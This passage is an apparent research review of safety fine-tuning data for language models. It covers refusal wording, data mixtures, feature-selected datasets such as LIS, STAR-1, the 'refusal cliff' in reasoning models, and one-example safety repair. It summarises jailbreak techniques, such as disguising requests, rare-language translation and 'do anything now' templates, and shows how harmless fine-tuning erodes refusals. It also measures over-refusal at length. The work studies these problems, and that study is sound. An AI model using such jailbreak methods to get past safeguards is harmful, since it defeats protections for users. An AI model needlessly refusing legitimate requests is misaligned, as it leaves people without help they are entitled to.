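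The rule from Lu and colleagues probably explains this. If hundreds of responses begin with the same few words, training on them makes the model more likely to begin that way on any similar prompt, and once it has written "I'm sorry, but", it nearly always refuses. A reason that names counterfeiting fits only requests about counterfeiting. Kim and Kim found that reasons naming the requested action did better than vague ones about "this kind of behavior", which is consistent with this explanation.

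On four jailbreak benchmarks, Kim and Kim's reason-only models were about as safe as those trained on refusals with reasons. Bare refusals gave less protection on these benchmarks for two of the four base models. One of these, Mistral, complied with an average of 27% of the harmful requests after training on bare refusals, compared with 15% after training on reasons alone. On a set of direct malicious instructions, however, leaving out the refusal seemed to make models slightly less safe. The reason-only models complied more often than the models trained on refusals with reasons in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dose, usually by a few percentage points and by nine at most.

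Developers may be able to keep refusals in the training data and still avoid most over-refusal by putting a reason before each refusal. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples, with and without these reasons. When GPT-4 wrote the reasons, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 36% to 4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the model did not comply with harmful requests more often.

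### How much general data to mix in

Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples and their share of the training set together. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) separated these two factors in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, while building a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese.

The question came up by accident. Expanding the safety set to 1,539 refusals without adding general examples cut the general share of the mix from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring the general share brought over-refusal down to 23.5%. Almost doubling the number of helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, with extra weight on people in crisis, brought it down to 11.8%.

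In the controlled experiment, the team kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied only the number of general examples, testing six shares from 10% to 60% of the mix. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at the lowest share to 5.9% when general data made up half, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. With up to 30% general data, the model responded safely to every harmful test prompt. Above that, it responded safely to between 87.5% and 93.8% of them.

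These percentages come from only 16 harmful prompts and 34 harmless ones. The apparent loss of safety is one or two prompts, and the rise in over-refusal at 60% is also two. The fall from 32.4% to 5.9% is stronger evidence, because refusals dropped from 11 out of 34 to 2. If the two models had the same true rate, a difference that large would occur only about once in a hundred comparisons. But the team trained only one model per mixture, so some of the difference could come from the randomness of training. Menezes and colleagues call the best range, 40% to 50%, exploratory.

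They later tested their chosen model, trained on 48% general data, on many more prompts. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 14.3%). On a separate benchmark, their judge model declined to grade some safety answers. The chosen model may still refuse to help someone who is trying to support a friend in crisis, which the overall rate of 9.2% doesn't reveal. Such a refusal could do far more harm than refusing a question about a Python process.

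General data can also dilute the safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,000 safety examples and 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. More general data protected the models' other abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

### Count, proportion or wording

The number of refusals does not do the damage by itself. Manacá's over-refusal varied from 6% to 32% with exactly the same 1,539 refusals.

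Proportion is a more likely explanation, because changing it changed Manacá's over-refusal rate. But no particular proportion seems to be safe or unsafe in general. Refusals made up 42% of the Manacá mixture with the lowest over-refusal, whereas the LLaMA model that over-refused more than half the time was trained on only 9% safety examples. The models, languages and test prompts all differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, a developer who copied a percentage from either study could get much worse results.

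The evidence that wording causes over-refusal is the strongest, because Kim and Kim changed the wording while keeping both the number and the proportion of safety examples fixed. For Llama 3.1, the effect of adding more examples also depended on their wording. Eight times as many bare refusals raised over-refusal by 32 percentage points, while eight times as many responses giving reasons raised it by one. Stock refusals probably caused much of the over-refusal in Bianchi and colleagues' study too, since most of their safety responses opened with one. A developer whose model refuses too much should therefore try rewriting the safety responses before removing any.

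Rewriting is unlikely to be enough, because Llama 3.1 still refused about three in ten harmless prompts after training on reasons alone. Its safety examples included no harmless requests that sound suspicious. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training set also lacked such requests. Li and colleagues, who selected training data by the features it activates inside a model, included 1,200 such requests alongside 1,200 harmful ones.

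## Less is Safer: 2,400 selected examples against 262,000

In November 2026, Li and colleagues presented Less is Safer (LIS), a dataset of 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that sound harmful, each with a suitable response. Models trained on LIS scored higher on a combined measure of safety and willingness to help than the same models trained on datasets of about 19,000, 26,000 and 262,000 examples. But one LIS model was much less safe despite its higher score, giving unsafe answers to 97 in every 1,000 harmful test requests, compared with 28 after training on the 19,000-example set.

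### Describing a prompt by its features

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, which people find hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry measures a feature, a pattern that often corresponds to a recognisable subject or piece of grammar. As Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Less is Enough*, a typical autoencoder turns the model's list *x* into feature values *z* and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

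z = ReLU(xW),  x̂ = zWᵀ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W is a table of weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list x̂. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers used such features to find gaps in a general instruction dataset, then generated 2,000 examples to fill them. These examples worked about as well as a competing dataset of 300,000.

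For LIS, Li and colleagues used a public autoencoder with 131,072 features, built for Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a feature as active in a prompt if it responded to any of the prompt's tokens. To find the features related to safety, they compared a set of harmful prompts with Alpaca's general ones. If a share *p* of the prompts in a set activate feature *j*, then

logodds(p) = log[(p + ε) / (1 − p + ε)]

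Score(j) = logodds(p_harmful) − logodds(p_general)

where ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Any feature with a positive score counts as safety-related.

Scoring by log-odds avoids penalizing features for being rare. Suppose one feature is active in 0.1% of general prompts and 1% of harmful ones, and another in 50% and 59%. The second has the larger difference in percentage points, but the first scores 2.31 and the second 0.36. A feature for biological weapons is likely to resemble the first.

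The method classed 54,390 features as safety-related, 70% of all those that the harmful prompts activated. One of the 50 highest-scoring features responds to words about pedicures. A language model that read the features' descriptions judged only 7,509 of the 54,390 to be about safety.

### Choosing prompts one at a time

The selection is greedy, meaning that each step takes the best remaining prompt without planning ahead. The best prompt is the one that adds the most new safety features per word:

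x* = argmax NewCov(xᵢ) / |xᵢ|

NewCov is the number of safety features in the prompt that no previously chosen prompt has, and |xᵢ| is the prompt's length in words. In the invented example below, the method must choose two of three prompts.

| Prompt | Words | Safety features | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | fraud, bribery, tax evasion, legal loopholes | 4/10 = 0.40 | already chosen |
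| B | 100 | fraud, bribery, hacking, weapons, stalking, threats, blackmail, role-play | 8/100 = 0.08 | 6/100 = 0.06 |
| C | 12 | fraud, bribery, self-harm | 3/12 = 0.25 | 1/12 = 0.08 |

The method chooses A and then C, which together cover five features. If it didn't divide by length, it would choose B and then A, which together cover ten. Li and colleagues accepted the lower coverage because long prompts activate more features, so a method that ignored length would fill the dataset with long jailbreaks. Among the real prompts, a 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked 8th. A 212-word request that kept returning to the justification of violent protest ranked last, at 18,773rd.

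### Writing harmless requests that sound harmful

For the other half, Li and colleagues used the same method to choose 1,200 mild prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. A language model rewrote each prompt to sound more dangerous, and a safety filter checked the result. If the filter didn't flag the prompt, the model rewrote it again. If the filter did flag it, a judge model assessed whether it was really harmful and, if so, sent it back with a reason. Only prompts that the filter flagged and the judge model rated harmless went into the dataset. Another model then wrote a response to each one that helped with the harmless part and warned about or declined the rest.

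One of these prompts began as a question about camouflaging skin imperfections. The judge rejected a version about hiding fresh marks from a teacher, because it would help someone conceal self-harm. It accepted a version about covering scratches from a broken bracelet so that nobody would treat them as a safety risk. The training response gives make-up advice and then crisis line details. Someone concealing self-harm might tell the same story, so the example is harmless only if the story is true. A professional reviewer checked 200 of the finished prompts and accepted 91%.

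Li and colleagues chose equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples after testing different mixtures on new prompts from the same two sources as the training data. With 1,200 of each, a Llama model answered 1.1% of harmful prompts unsafely and refused 1.4% of harmless ones. On outside benchmarks, the same mixture produced rates of 4.4% and 27.7%. The training settings also differed, but the nearly twentyfold rise in over-refusal shows that a test on held-out prompts from the training sources can greatly underestimate the problem.

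### The comparison with larger datasets

Two of the larger datasets come from *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025). A model without safety training generated characters, such as a manipulative hacker, and harmful requests written in their voices. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples. TRIDENT-Edge has 18,773 examples and adds six jailbreaking methods, such as translating a request into a less common language. Both sets contain only harmful requests, because a filter removed the rest. The harmful half of LIS comes from TRIDENT-Edge.

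The largest set, WildJailbreak, comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which extracted about 105,000 jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations, grouped them into 5,700 clusters, and then combined tactics to disguise harmful requests. The set also includes plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, and harmless ones that look like jailbreaks.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on each dataset with the same settings, after first teaching the Llama model to follow instructions with Alpaca. They also trained on random samples of 2,400 examples from each large dataset, which helps separate the effect of size from that of content. WildJailbreak's makers had mixed it with 300,000 general examples, but Li and colleagues used it alone.

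They measured unsafe rates on six test sets and over-refusal on five, then defined three scores:

- "Recall" is 100% minus the average unsafe rate.
- "Precision" is 100% minus the average over-refusal rate.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision usually means the share of refusals that were justified, so these F1 scores are not comparable with standard F1 scores, such as those *WildTeaming at Scale* reports for XSTest. The table converts the averages into errors per 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

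| Training data | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: needless refusals | Llama: F1 | Qwen: unsafe answers | Qwen: needless refusals | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 | 44 | 277 | 82.3 | 97 | 159 | 87.1 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 23 | 520 | 64.3 | 51 | 354 | 76.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 20 | 492 | 67.0 | 28 | 403 | 74.0 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 31 | 478 | 67.8 | 42 | 353 | 77.3 |
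| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 25 | 507 | 65.5 | 39 | 374 | 75.8 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 177 | 368 | 71.5 | 102 | 332 | 76.6 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 108 | 285 | 79.4 | 101 | 285 | 79.7 |

LIS has the highest F1 on both models. It made fewer errors of both kinds than WildJailbreak, but its lead on Llama depends on one over-refusal benchmark, FalseReject, where the LIS model refused 10.5% of prompts and the WildJailbreak model 48.7%. Without that benchmark, WildJailbreak would have the higher F1 on Llama, 82.4 to 79.5, though LIS would still lead on Qwen. LIS's harmless half comes from a method inspired by the one behind FalseReject, so the benchmark may favour LIS. On XSTest, the LIS-trained Llama refused 34.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6.4% for the WildJailbreak-trained one.

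LIS beat both versions of TRIDENT entirely by refusing less. Its models gave more unsafe answers than every TRIDENT model, including those trained on random samples of the same size. The gap was widest for Qwen on S-Eval, a benchmark with both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which disguise them. The LIS model answered 26.2% of the jailbreaks unsafely, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all of TRIDENT-Edge. On plain harmful requests, the rates were 16.3% and 2.5%.

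### What the selection contributed

To test the selection method, Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful examples from TRIDENT-Core in five ways and trained Llama on each set. One method grouped prompts by meaning and took representatives from each group. Another chose examples that covered as few features as possible. The table gives each model's unsafe rate.

| Selection method | S-Eval, plain requests | S-Eval, jailbreaks | Average of six test sets |
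|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0% | 24.3% | 13.1% |
| Fewest features | 6.8% | 26.4% | 13.2% |
| Groups by meaning | 7.5% | 24.4% | 12.2% |
| Most new features | 9.3% | 16.9% | 10.9% |
| Most new features per word | 6.4% | 17.3% | 8.9% |

The method used for LIS did best on five of the six test sets, but coverage explains only part of this. Choosing prompts to cover as few features as possible was only 0.1 percentage points worse on average than choosing at random. Ignoring length, which favours prompts that each cover many features, gave the best result on S-Eval's jailbreaks but the worst on its plain requests. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a better balance of long and short prompts.

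The advantage also nearly disappeared under the settings of the main comparison, which used a learning rate ten times higher. A Llama model reached 97.9% recall when trained on 2,400 harmful examples that Li and colleagues selected by features, and 97.7% when trained on a random 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge. The selected set also caused slightly more over-refusal. Careful selection may matter most when the dataset is very small or the training is light. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that balancing safety examples across categories cut a harmfulness score from 1.48 to 1.32 with 150 examples, but only from 0.57 to 0.53 with 1,000.

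The list of features to cover is also somewhat arbitrary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. When Li and colleagues adapted their autoencoder to safety text and rebuilt LIS, only 914 of the 2,400 examples were the same. F1 rose by 0.9 points on Qwen and fell by 2.9 on Llama. The F1 results are reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse the method, but the small overlap means that high feature coverage is relative to one autoencoder's features, and a different autoencoder might reveal other gaps.

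There is stronger evidence that a dataset needs to cover a wide range of harms. Wu and colleagues trained one model on only two of TRIDENT's 14 categories of harm and another on all of them. The first model was somewhat safer than the second in those two categories but less safe in the other 12.

### What each half contributed

Li and colleagues also trained Llama on 2,400 examples of each kind alone. With only harmful requests, recall was 97.91% but precision was 43.52%, so the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. With only harmless requests, precision was 81.89% but recall fell to 72.60%. The full LIS mixture reached 95.62% recall and 72.27% precision.

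Most of LIS's advantage over TRIDENT therefore comes from including harmless requests. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen harmful requests paired with LIS's harmless half, so it doesn't show how much the feature selection contributed to the final score. The closest substitute is a version of LIS built with the features that a language model had judged to be about safety. Its recall on Llama was 95.6%, almost the same as LIS's, but its precision was 11 points lower. The selection may have mattered more for the harmless half than for the harmful one.

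The harmless half also changed how the model handled harmful requests. About 65% of the training responses in that half end with a sentence like "I hope this helps". After training on LIS, Llama ended 20% of its safe answers to S-Eval's jailbreaks that way, while models trained only on harmful requests never did. Li and colleagues see this as a useful habit of helping with the legitimate part of a request and declining the rest. But it may be riskier than a plain refusal, because the model has to separate the two parts correctly every time.

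### How one score hides two kinds of error

F1 gives recall and precision symmetrical roles in its formula, but it does not weigh the two errors equally. It responds more to whichever score is lower. For a small change, the effect of one point of precision relative to one point of recall is

(∂F1/∂precision) / (∂F1/∂recall) = (recall / precision)²

For Llama trained on all of TRIDENT-Edge, which has 98.0% recall and 50.8% precision, preventing one needless refusal would raise F1 as much as preventing 3.7 unsafe answers, given equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Few developers would weight the two errors that way for requests about poisoning someone.

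This weighting can produce odd rankings. Llama trained only on the kind of harmless requests LIS uses has an F1 of 77.0, ten points above the model trained on TRIDENT-Edge. Yet it gives 274 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 20 for the TRIDENT-Edge model.

A developer can instead state what each error costs. Suppose a model receives H harmful and B harmless requests, and has an unsafe rate *u* and an over-refusal rate *r*. If an unsafe answer is *c* times as bad as a needless refusal, then

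total cost = c × H × u + B × r

With 1,000 requests of each kind, the Qwen model trained on LIS has a weighted error total of 97*c* + 159, and the one trained on all of TRIDENT-Edge has a total of 28*c* + 403, where *c* is how many times as bad an unsafe answer is as the other error. If both errors are equally bad, LIS has the lower total, 256 to 431. If an unsafe answer is ten times as bad, TRIDENT-Edge has the lower total, 683 to 1,129. The totals are equal when *c* is about 3.5 for Qwen and about 9 for Llama.

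The mix of requests matters just as much. If there were 100 harmless requests that sound suspicious for every harmful one, an unsafe answer would have to be about 350 times as bad as a needless refusal before TRIDENT-Edge was the better choice for Qwen. Writing an insulting poem surely isn't that bad, but helping someone make a nerve agent is far worse than 350 needless refusals. No one dataset is the better choice for both kinds of request, and the average unsafe rate combines them.

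*Qwen-Scope* (2026) shows the same pattern with a similar method of finding features that a safety dataset lacks and generating examples to activate them. Trained on 4,000 generated and 4,000 existing examples, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.75 on safety and helpfulness, close to the 78.75 it reached with 120,000 examples. Compared with 8,000 existing examples, the mixture cut needless refusals from 34.5% to 20.5% but raised unsafe answers from 22% to 24%, even though the generated examples covered 99.74% of the targeted safety features.

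### When more examples help

The random samples of 2,400 examples produced most of TRIDENT's effect. On Llama, using all 19,000 examples of TRIDENT-Edge instead of 2,400 cut unsafe answers only from 23 to 20 per 1,000. For TRIDENT-Core, using eleven times as many examples cut them from 31 to 25. Wu and colleagues limited each dataset to 3,000 examples in their own comparisons, so TRIDENT's success there is not evidence that larger sets work better.

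On Qwen, however, using all of TRIDENT-Edge raised recall by only 2.3 percentage points but cut unsafe answers by almost half, from 51 to 28. Over-refusal also rose, from 354 to 403, so part of the gain may reflect more caution.

The full WildJailbreak set raised Llama's recall by 7 points but Qwen's by only 0.1. It also cut needless refusals by 83 per 1,000 on Llama and 47 per 1,000 on Qwen. Its extra examples include many harmless requests, which probably explains why more data reduced needless refusals here but increased them for Bianchi and colleagues, whose safety data contained only refusals.

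More data doesn't make up for unsuitable data, either. A random sample of 2,400 WildJailbreak examples contains about as many harmful requests as LIS, but the Llama model trained on it gave four times as many unsafe answers as the one trained on LIS. The model trained on all 262,000 examples still gave more than twice as many as the LIS model.

The best case for a large set comes from the WildJailbreak paper, which trained Llama 2 7B on 150,000 general examples and increasing amounts of WildJailbreak. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded. The jailbreaks are templates people wrote to make a model play an AI that can "do anything now".

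| WildJailbreak examples | Plain harmful requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 33.7% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| 40,000 | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 14.3% |

Two thousand examples were enough to stop most plain harmful requests, but a third of the jailbreaks still worked. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that 2,000 examples were plenty. The benefit against jailbreaks seems to level off at around 40,000 examples. With 200,000 examples, and twice as much general data, 14.0% of jailbreaks still succeeded.

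The kind of example mattered more than the number. After training on 2,000 jailbreak-style examples, both harmful and harmless, 42.0% of the human-written jailbreaks still worked, compared with 46.3% after training on 60,000 plain examples. On WildJailbreak's own disguised requests, the success rates were 10.8% and 57.0%, respectively. In a larger run with only harmful safety examples, the model refused 54.4% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% when the training data included all four kinds of example.

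Large sets take more compute to train on, which might matter to a university group but is unlikely to matter to a major developer that has spent months on pretraining. Li and colleagues estimated that training on LIS takes about one hour on a single chip, while the original WildJailbreak recipe, including its general data, would take 289 chip-hours, or about a day and a half on eight chips.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a small set may leave "certain extreme scenarios under-covered", and that the models that wrote the synthetic half limit its quality and variety. A larger set can cover more rare situations, but only if its makers thought to include them. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset, too, will probably not cover new jailbreak methods.

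## Training on one to a thousand safety examples, and how long the effect lasts

Several research groups have made models refuse most harmful test requests by training them on a thousand examples, ten or even one, compared with the 2,400 in LIS. Most of these models either reason at length before answering or had lost some earlier safety training. Few of the experiments checked whether the refusals lasted through further training.

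### Why training for reasoning can weaken refusals

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it gives its answer. Developers make one by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or by distillation, fine-tuning a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. This training often makes the model less safe, even when the data contains nothing harmful. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning it on about a thousand worked problems. The chat model answered 82.8% of harmful requests safely, and the reasoning model 38.3%.

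*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gives two causes. Reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and its chain of thought can make a request seem less harmful than it is, for example by assuming that a question about picking locks comes from a locksmith.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state *h* at one token and estimates the chance that the model will refuse:

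P(refusal) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. In several unsafe reasoning models, this probability stayed high for most of the chain of thought, about as high as in safer models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers call this pattern the refusal cliff.

The probe may partly detect harmful subjects instead of an intention to refuse, because its training data paired refusals with harmful requests and ordinary answers with harmless ones. But the researchers' interpretation is supported by what happened when they switched off the 3% of attention heads (parts that carry information between tokens) that most suppressed refusal. The share of harmful answers fell below 10%. The models could evidently still refuse, so a few examples might be enough to make them refuse.

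### STAR-1: a thousand examples with reasoning

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 collections. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, was then given each request with the relevant policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results out of 10 for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.

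To reduce these to 1,000 without losing variety, the researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest discard score:

discard score = (share of examples from its source) × (share in its category)

The score was zero unless both shares were at least average, which protected rare sources and categories.

Five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples. The table shows the average share of safe answers on four benchmarks and the average score on five reasoning tests.

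| Model size (parameters) | Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, safety rose by 40.0 percentage points and reasoning fell by 1.1.

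Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning, on the two smallest models. Training on SafeChain raised the share of safe answers to about 71% on both, compared with 90.3% and 93.3% for STAR-1. Training on a random 1,000 SafeChain examples raised it to about 67%, so the other 39,000 added about four points. The quality filter explains part of STAR-1's lead, since 1,000 STAR-1 examples with lower marks averaged 80%.

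The written reasoning mattered too, since removing it from the examples lowered safety by 18.5 points across three reasoning models. But for ordinary chat models, the answers alone worked better. Safety examples seem to work best when they are in the format the model normally writes in.

All 1,000 requests in STAR-1 are harmful, so models trained on it predictably refused many harmless requests too. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models refused an average of 31% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Adding up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones to the training set reduced this to 22%, but unsafe answers rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

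*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models refuse when they can discover a harmful aim only by combining fragments scattered through a long text. Safety training for reasoning models, including STAR-1, helped but did not make refusals reliable. STAR-1's own four benchmarks were not designed to test this.

The loss in reasoning may not be as small in other models either. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1, its reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. They used a learning rate five times as high and a different mix of tests, so the dataset alone doesn't explain the drop. Part of it seems to come from training on examples in another model's style. When s1.1-7B first rewrote the examples in its own words, the score rose to 44.1%. With DirectRefusal, a set of blunt refusals with almost no reasoning, the same step raised the score from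 18.5% to 48.7%.

### Choosing 700 examples by the size of the cliff

Yin and colleagues used their probe to select training data from 40,000 WildJailbreak examples. They scored each example by how far the model's estimated chance of refusing fell:

misalignment score = highest refusal probability during reasoning − refusal probability at the end

They then trained on the 700 examples with the largest falls, to focus training on requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway. The table shows the share of attacks that produced harmful answers from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

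| Training data | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Models trained on the 700 examples gave two to six times as many harmful answers as those trained on the full set. The researchers call the two sets "comparable", which is fair when both are measured against the untrained models. The smaller set preserved general ability slightly better. Models trained on it lost about one point on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with two or more for the full set.

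The main comparison doesn't include a random sample of 700 examples, so it can't show how much the selection helped. With TRIDENT, random samples produced most of the full set's effect. The selection method also requires access to a model's internal state, and another model might need a different 700 examples.

### Ten examples

Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three safety datasets. One of these, R1-ACT, teaches the model to state whether a request is harmful before it answers. In the table, the safe-answer figures are averages over three benchmarks, and the needless-refusal figures are from XSTest.

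| Dataset | Examples | Safe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 0.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 48.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 18.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 56.2% |

Ten examples cannot cover the range of harmful requests, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to recognise them. This fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, at least for refusing fairly straightforward requests.

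Training on so few examples also caused heavy over-refusal. R1-ACT shows why most clearly. The full set includes harmless requests, so its standard phrasing sometimes leads to "harmful" and sometimes to "not harmful". The ten sampled examples were all harmful requests, so the same phrasing always led to a refusal, and the model saw no examples of when to help. Xue and colleagues found the same problem with larger sets.

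After training on all 959 R1-ACT examples, the model still gave harmful answers to 40.0% of prompts from BeaverTails, a fourth safety benchmark. This result differs from the average of the other three, and some of the difference may be because a different grader scored BeaverTails.

### One example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged the safety of several chat models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They then trained each damaged model ten times on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests.

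| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

The example brought each model back to about its original level, or slightly below. That level was not always good, since the repaired Mistral still answered about one in six harmful requests. The method also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

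The researchers chose the example from 256 candidates. They looked for one that would minimise

D(original, repaired) on harmful requests + D(fine-tuned, repaired) on ordinary tasks

where D measures how much two models' response probabilities differ. The repaired model should therefore refuse like the original while keeping what it had since learned. It largely did. When the earlier fine-tuning was on harmless tasks, such as writing database queries, the repair changed task scores by at most 0.3 points.

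The choice of example mattered. In tests on Llama 2, three general refusals each cut the rate of harmful answers from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal to write malware left the rate at 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice left it at 15.2%. Zhang and colleagues tested usefulness on mathematics, summaries, database queries and general knowledge, but none of these tests was designed to measure over-refusal, which the ten-example results suggest is the main risk.

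A single example was enough partly because these models had already undergone extensive safety training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, adding 50 random safety examples to 20,000 general ones lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score only from 2.37 to 2.16 on a scale of 0 to 4. The general data also diluted the effect of those 50 examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on the safety example alone.

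### The low-rank explanation

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, and each training example pushes them in some direction, called the gradient. Zhang and colleagues split the gradient from a safety example into perpendicular directions and measured the strength σᵢ of each. The share carried by the *k* strongest is

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where *r* is the total number of directions. In four models, the 20 strongest directions carried between 86% and 95% of the gradient, although a weight table in models of this size can have about 4,000. "Low rank" means that a few directions do nearly all the work.

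The main directions for one general refusal also overlapped strongly with those for the whole candidate set, at between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Training on one general refusal therefore pushes the model in much the same direction as training on many.

A map with only two directions gives the idea. Up means refusing more harmful requests, and right means doing better at a new task.

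```
refuses harmful    A                     C
requests             \                   ^
                       \                 |
         fine-tuning     \               |  one safety
                           \             |  example
                             \           |
answers them                   \------>  B

                   weak at task     strong at task
```

Fine-tuning makes the original model better at the task but less safe. Training on one safety example then changes the model almost entirely in a direction that improves safety, so it keeps its new skill. A hundred different refusals would mostly change it in the same direction, so they add little.

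Zhang and colleagues tested this by moving damaged models directly along the 20 strongest directions, without ordinary training. Safety returned to its earlier level. When they moved the models more than about 1.2 times the standard step, the models began refusing harmless requests. Moving in the same direction can evidently produce both safety and over-refusal, which may explain why such small datasets so easily cause both.

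They also prove that, if the low-rank picture holds and the training error behaves well, the number of training steps grows as

steps ∝ r × log(initial error / target error)

where *r* now stands for the effective number of directions. The number of weights doesn't appear, which fits the finding that Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. However, the proof concerns the error on the training example. It doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse anything else.

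Part of the low-rank result may have little to do with safety. The rank of the gradient from one text can't exceed the number of tokens in the text, so a short example will always give a fairly low rank. The overlap between refusals is better evidence, but refusals also share stock phrases. Comparing them with equally short, similarly worded harmless answers would show how much of the overlap comes from safety.

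### How ordinary training erodes refusals

A model's safety can decline when a customer fine-tunes it for a harmless purpose. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training Llama 3.1 to summarise conversations raised its score on that task from 42.5 to 71.3, but also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 1.5% to 30.9%. Training on school mathematics raised that share less, to 7.6%.

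*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmful answers sometimes peak after as few as 100 harmless training examples. It argues that such training disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that models still recognise harmful requests after this training. A broken link would explain why safety is easy to lose and to restore.

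One remedy is to mix some safety examples into the later training data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tests which ones work best. The researchers sorted safety examples written by Bianchi and colleagues by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it, then added between 50 and 1,000 of them to 20,000 Alpaca examples. In ten trials with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

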